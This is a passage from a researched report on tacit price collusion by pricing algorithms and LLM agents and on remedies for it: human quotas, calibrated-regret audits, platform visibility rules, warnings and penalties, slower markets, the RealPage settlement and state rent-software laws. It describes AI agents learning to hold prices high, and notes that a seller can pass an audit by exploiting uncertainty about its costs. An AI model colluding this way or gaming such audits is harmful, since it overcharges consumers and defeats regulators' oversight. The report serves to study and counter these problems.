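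The article doesn't specify what share of decisions a person must review or how many errors they must catch. It comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, 9% of false matches get past both. If both rely on the same AI assistant and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%.

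## Market rules that preserve or replace the effect of people

A market rule could keep places open for human sellers, relying on people's independent judgment as the AI Act's two-person check does. Other rules are meant to keep prices just as low when all the sellers are machines.

### Reserving places for people

The most direct rule would reserve some places in a market for people or cap the AI share. Werner's laboratory experiment gives a rough idea of the effect because it fixed the number of human sellers, as a quota would. One human seller lowered the price in markets with two sellers, but markets with three sellers needed two. In German petrol markets, one station without the new software seemed to be enough to keep prices down, so a quota there could have been very small.

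A quota has to match the way people affect the market. If the cheapest seller serves nearly everybody, a regulator could reserve five places for human sellers and let the number of algorithms grow. On a road, five human drivers would have less effect as traffic increased, so the rule would have to limit AI agents to about half of all drivers.

Neither kind of quota ensures that people decide for themselves, and an inspector could hardly tell whether a shopkeeper was copying prices from an AI assistant. The reserved seats may also be hard to fill, because pricing by hand takes time and, in the theory of Collina and colleagues, the person who brings down a high price gains almost nothing by it. A regulator might have to pay people to stay, and people with little at stake may not compete as hard as shopkeepers do. A small number of reserved seats can work only while the people in them can serve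 enough customers and react in time.

### Auditing sellers for regret

American courts generally do not penalize tacit collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote the judge Stephen Breyer, who asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit they propose comes close to requiring this of algorithms. A seller passes if its prices were nearly the best replies to the prices its rivals actually charged, regardless of how those rivals might have reacted if the seller had charged different prices.

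The audit measures calibrated regret. Ordinary regret compares a seller's record with the best single price. Calibrated regret also asks, for each price the seller used, whether another price would have earned more in those same rounds:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\sigma(p_t),q_t)-u(p_t,q_t)\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 3 wherever you charged 4". In the market with 60 buyers, two algorithms that always charge 4 earn 120 each per round, and either would have earned 180 at a price of 3. Each has a regret of 60 a round and fails. (Two sellers who both charge 2 would pass, since dropping to 1 earns the same 60.)

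An auditor can't observe what an untried price would have earned. The 2024 version therefore requires each algorithm to choose its price at random, giving every price at least a small chance, and to record each price's probability along with its sales. If an algorithm gives a price a 2% chance, the auditor counts each sale at that price 50 times. Hartline and colleagues show that any algorithm with low regret can add these experiments at little cost.

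*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price, since a shop may have good reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. For example, if a shop sold 40 units at 2.99, it could have sold at most 40 at 3.00. A seller passes if its regret is low even under this assumption.

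Auditing both sellers for missed profits can detect arrangements that keep prices high without threats. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high this way when a no-regret seller's rival plays its best strategy against it. The no-regret seller would pass the audit, but in the earlier example with random prices, the rival would fail. It earns about 0.37 a round and could have earned almost 1 by always pricing just below the no-regret seller.

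An audit of ordinary regret would still miss some cases. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads another seller's simple learning algorithm to set high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither has ordinary regret. At least one must fail the test for calibrated regret, however, because two sellers who both pass it cannot earn such high profits.

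A seller with high prices can pass the audit if the auditor is unsure of its costs. The audit assumes whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. In the market with 60 buyers, a seller whose product costs nothing could pass at a price of 4 if the auditor thought a cost of 2 was plausible. At that cost, selling to 30 buyers at 4 and selling to 60 buyers at 3 both bring a profit of 60. In the 2025 simulations, Q-learning sellers with high prices had high regret when the assumed range of costs was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far beyond their true cost. A regulator would therefore have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry.

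Hartline and colleagues want every pricing algorithm to pass their test, so their rule would work in a market without people. Many people would fail the same test. Most of Werner's participants who faced one algorithm would have failed because they kept their price at 4.

Collina and colleagues suggest auditing sellers with low profits, because in their model a single low-profit seller with no regret can limit the market price. But the other agents could learn which seller has to pass the audit and settle on new strategies that keep the price high anyway.

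Auditing two sellers for calibrated regret would be safer. If their products are identical, the price eventually falls close to the competitive level whatever the other sellers do. A seller charging the highest price that either of the two uses can make sales only when the other charges it too, and it would then have earned more by charging slightly less. Neither can keep using that price without regret unless another seller is already charging almost nothing, and the same reasoning applies to the next price down. If products differ, each seller has some customers of its own, so a regulator would have more reason to audit every seller.

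### Giving visibility to sellers who cut prices

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers. Amazon's buy box does something similar. The seller who wins it may get 80% or more of a product's sales, and the current price largely determines who wins. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tested two rules of this kind on Q-learning sellers.

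Under the simpler rule, buyers see only the cheapest sellers, so they pay less but have fewer products to choose from. The table gives results for two sellers when every buyer sees only one, almost always the cheaper one. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

| | More distinct products | More similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price without the rule | 1.47 | 1.10 |
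| Monopoly price without the rule | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Algorithms' price without the rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Change in price with the rule | −7% | −8% |
| Change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |

The result also depended on how the algorithms learned. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 70% of buyers seeing only one product. The rule helped buyers in about 82% of combinations when the products were similar, but in only about 14% when the products were more distinct.

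The second rule lets a seller who cuts its price keep its visibility in later rounds. It loses that visibility only if it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 in the market with 60 buyers, and one seller cuts its price from 4 to 3. Its rival would have to charge less than 0 to win the visibility back, so the undercutter earns 180 in every later round instead of 120. Because the rival can no longer punish the cut, even a very patient seller has no reason to keep its price at 4.

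Johnson and colleagues prove that sellers can't sustain any price above cost if the margin is large enough. In the simulations, prices fell much further than under the simpler rule, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), concludes that gains may require rules like this one, which depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. The drawback of unequal treatment is that a newcomer who is only slightly cheaper can't win the place. A platform may also lose money, depending on how it charges sellers.

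A platform could also use software to find the rule. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained an algorithm to choose buy-box rules for a market whose sellers were also learning. The rules it found prevented collusion, and they still worked well for buyers when sellers behaved differently than in training or had costs outside the training range.

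All these simulated markets contained only algorithms, so the rules don't depend on people. The rules could also make a remaining manual seller more disruptive, since that person would gain more buyers by undercutting and, under the second rule, keep them longer.

### A warning, a penalty and a random seller

LLM agents may respond to other kinds of intervention because they read instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three interventions on pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the two wordings from Fish and colleagues. The table shows average prices in the last 50 of 300 rounds.

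| Intervention | Agents told to protect profit | Agents told that undercutting sells more | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning removed about half of the excess in the first column, and the penalty removed most of it. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Agents saw only their profit after the penalty, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. A regulator could therefore influence such agents through their earnings alone, but would need a good estimate of the competitive price.

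The third seller resembles a person who prices irregularly and ignores rivals. It drew its prices from around 1.47, so it wasn't undercutting aggressively, but the two agents' prices still ended up below the competitive price for that market. Some of the fall is ordinary competition from an extra seller, although in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, adding a third patient LLM agent raised the average price.

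A program that sells at random prices might therefore replace part of the effect of a person in a market with no people left. But it would have to hold real stock and serve real customers, so it would be a much larger intervention than an audit. The results are also preliminary, because they come from one model and seven runs for each combination.

### Slower markets

Slower trading could give people time to act. In 2015 the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that financial exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then execute all matching orders at a single price. Orders that arrived first within the interval would have no advantage.

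Holding an auction every tenth of a second is enough to end a race between algorithms, but the interval is too short for a person to make a decision. In the earlier example of six people and six fast robots, people made 5% of the decisions, and auctions at this interval would not change that. If the exchange instead held an auction every two seconds, which is how long each person took to decide, each trader could submit one final order per auction, and the people's share would rise to 50%.

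The algorithms could still collude. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, all orders in a period traded at one price, as in a batch auction, and the algorithms still learned to hold back. Longer intervals also do little if very few people remain, because one person among 99 algorithms would still submit only 1% of the orders.

In shops, a limit on repricing would remove the advantage Brown and MacKay describe, in which a fast algorithm responds to a slower seller's price cut before that seller can profit from it. But the limit would not make the algorithms discount future profits much more. If a seller values money a year away at 90% of money now, its discount factor is about 0.9997 when prices are set daily, far above the 2/3 needed to sustain a price of 4 in the two-seller market. Prices would have to stay fixed for almost four years to bring the discount factor below 2/3. The limit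 would therefore still work only if some seller, whether a person or a machine, is inclined to undercut.

Slow pricing doesn't stop people from colluding either. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. The economists Byrne and de Roos found that stations in Perth gradually learned to follow one large company in raising prices on the same day each week, and that their margins grew.

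### The RealPage settlement

The US company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords had used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. The case raises the question of whether a landlord who accepts a recommended price has made an independent decision, though it isn't purely about machine coordination, because the landlords chose a common tool.

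According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement requires RealPage to let landlords reject or override its recommended prices, and forbids it to require or reward acceptance. Landlords can still accept prices automatically, but each must set the conditions for doing so. RealPage had previously allowed recommendations to rise above an upper limit but not to fall below a lower one. Under the settlement, any leeway must be the same in both directions, and each landlord chooses how much to allow.

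The settlement also allows the software, with narrow exceptions, to use only public information and the landlord's own records when recommending a price. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. These limits work even if nobody looks at the recommendations. The freedom to override the recommendations helps renters only if landlords use it. A landlord can comply by setting the conditions once and leaving the software to run.

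MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported that some states have argued that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims.

Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies. A federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Settlements don't establish whether the landlords' decisions were independent.

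### Does a person's approval make a price independent?

State laws treat human approval differently, and New York's 2025 law on rent software gives it little weight. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains that one landlord's use of software that coordinates rents counts as an unlawful agreement, even if the landlords never reached an understanding. A landlord who considers the software's recommendation and then charges a different rent might still break the law. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* warns that basing a decision on the recommendation may be enough to violate it.

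A federal judge has temporarily blocked part of that law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts protected speech. New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

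California gives more weight to the human decision. Its law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools in any industry that are shared by two or more users and use competitors' data. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that the law bans using such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately bans coercing anyone to adopt the tool's recommendations. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies facing a conspiracy claim to show that they set their price independently. It adds that legislative materials treat coercion as penalising a firm for declining the recommended price.

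Since January 2026, Connecticut has prohibited anyone from using software that draws on competitors' confidential data to set residential rents, even if the software only advises the landlord, who then exercises independent judgement. New Jersey will restrict algorithmic coordination of rents from July 2027.

Unlike a right to override, a ban on shared software doesn't weaken as fewer people set prices. But it may not cover separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* notes that cases are often hard to bring when an algorithm reacts to competitors' prices without any agreement. The RealPage settlement still lets software use public information, and advertised rents may be enough for two landlords' programs to detect and punish a price cut.
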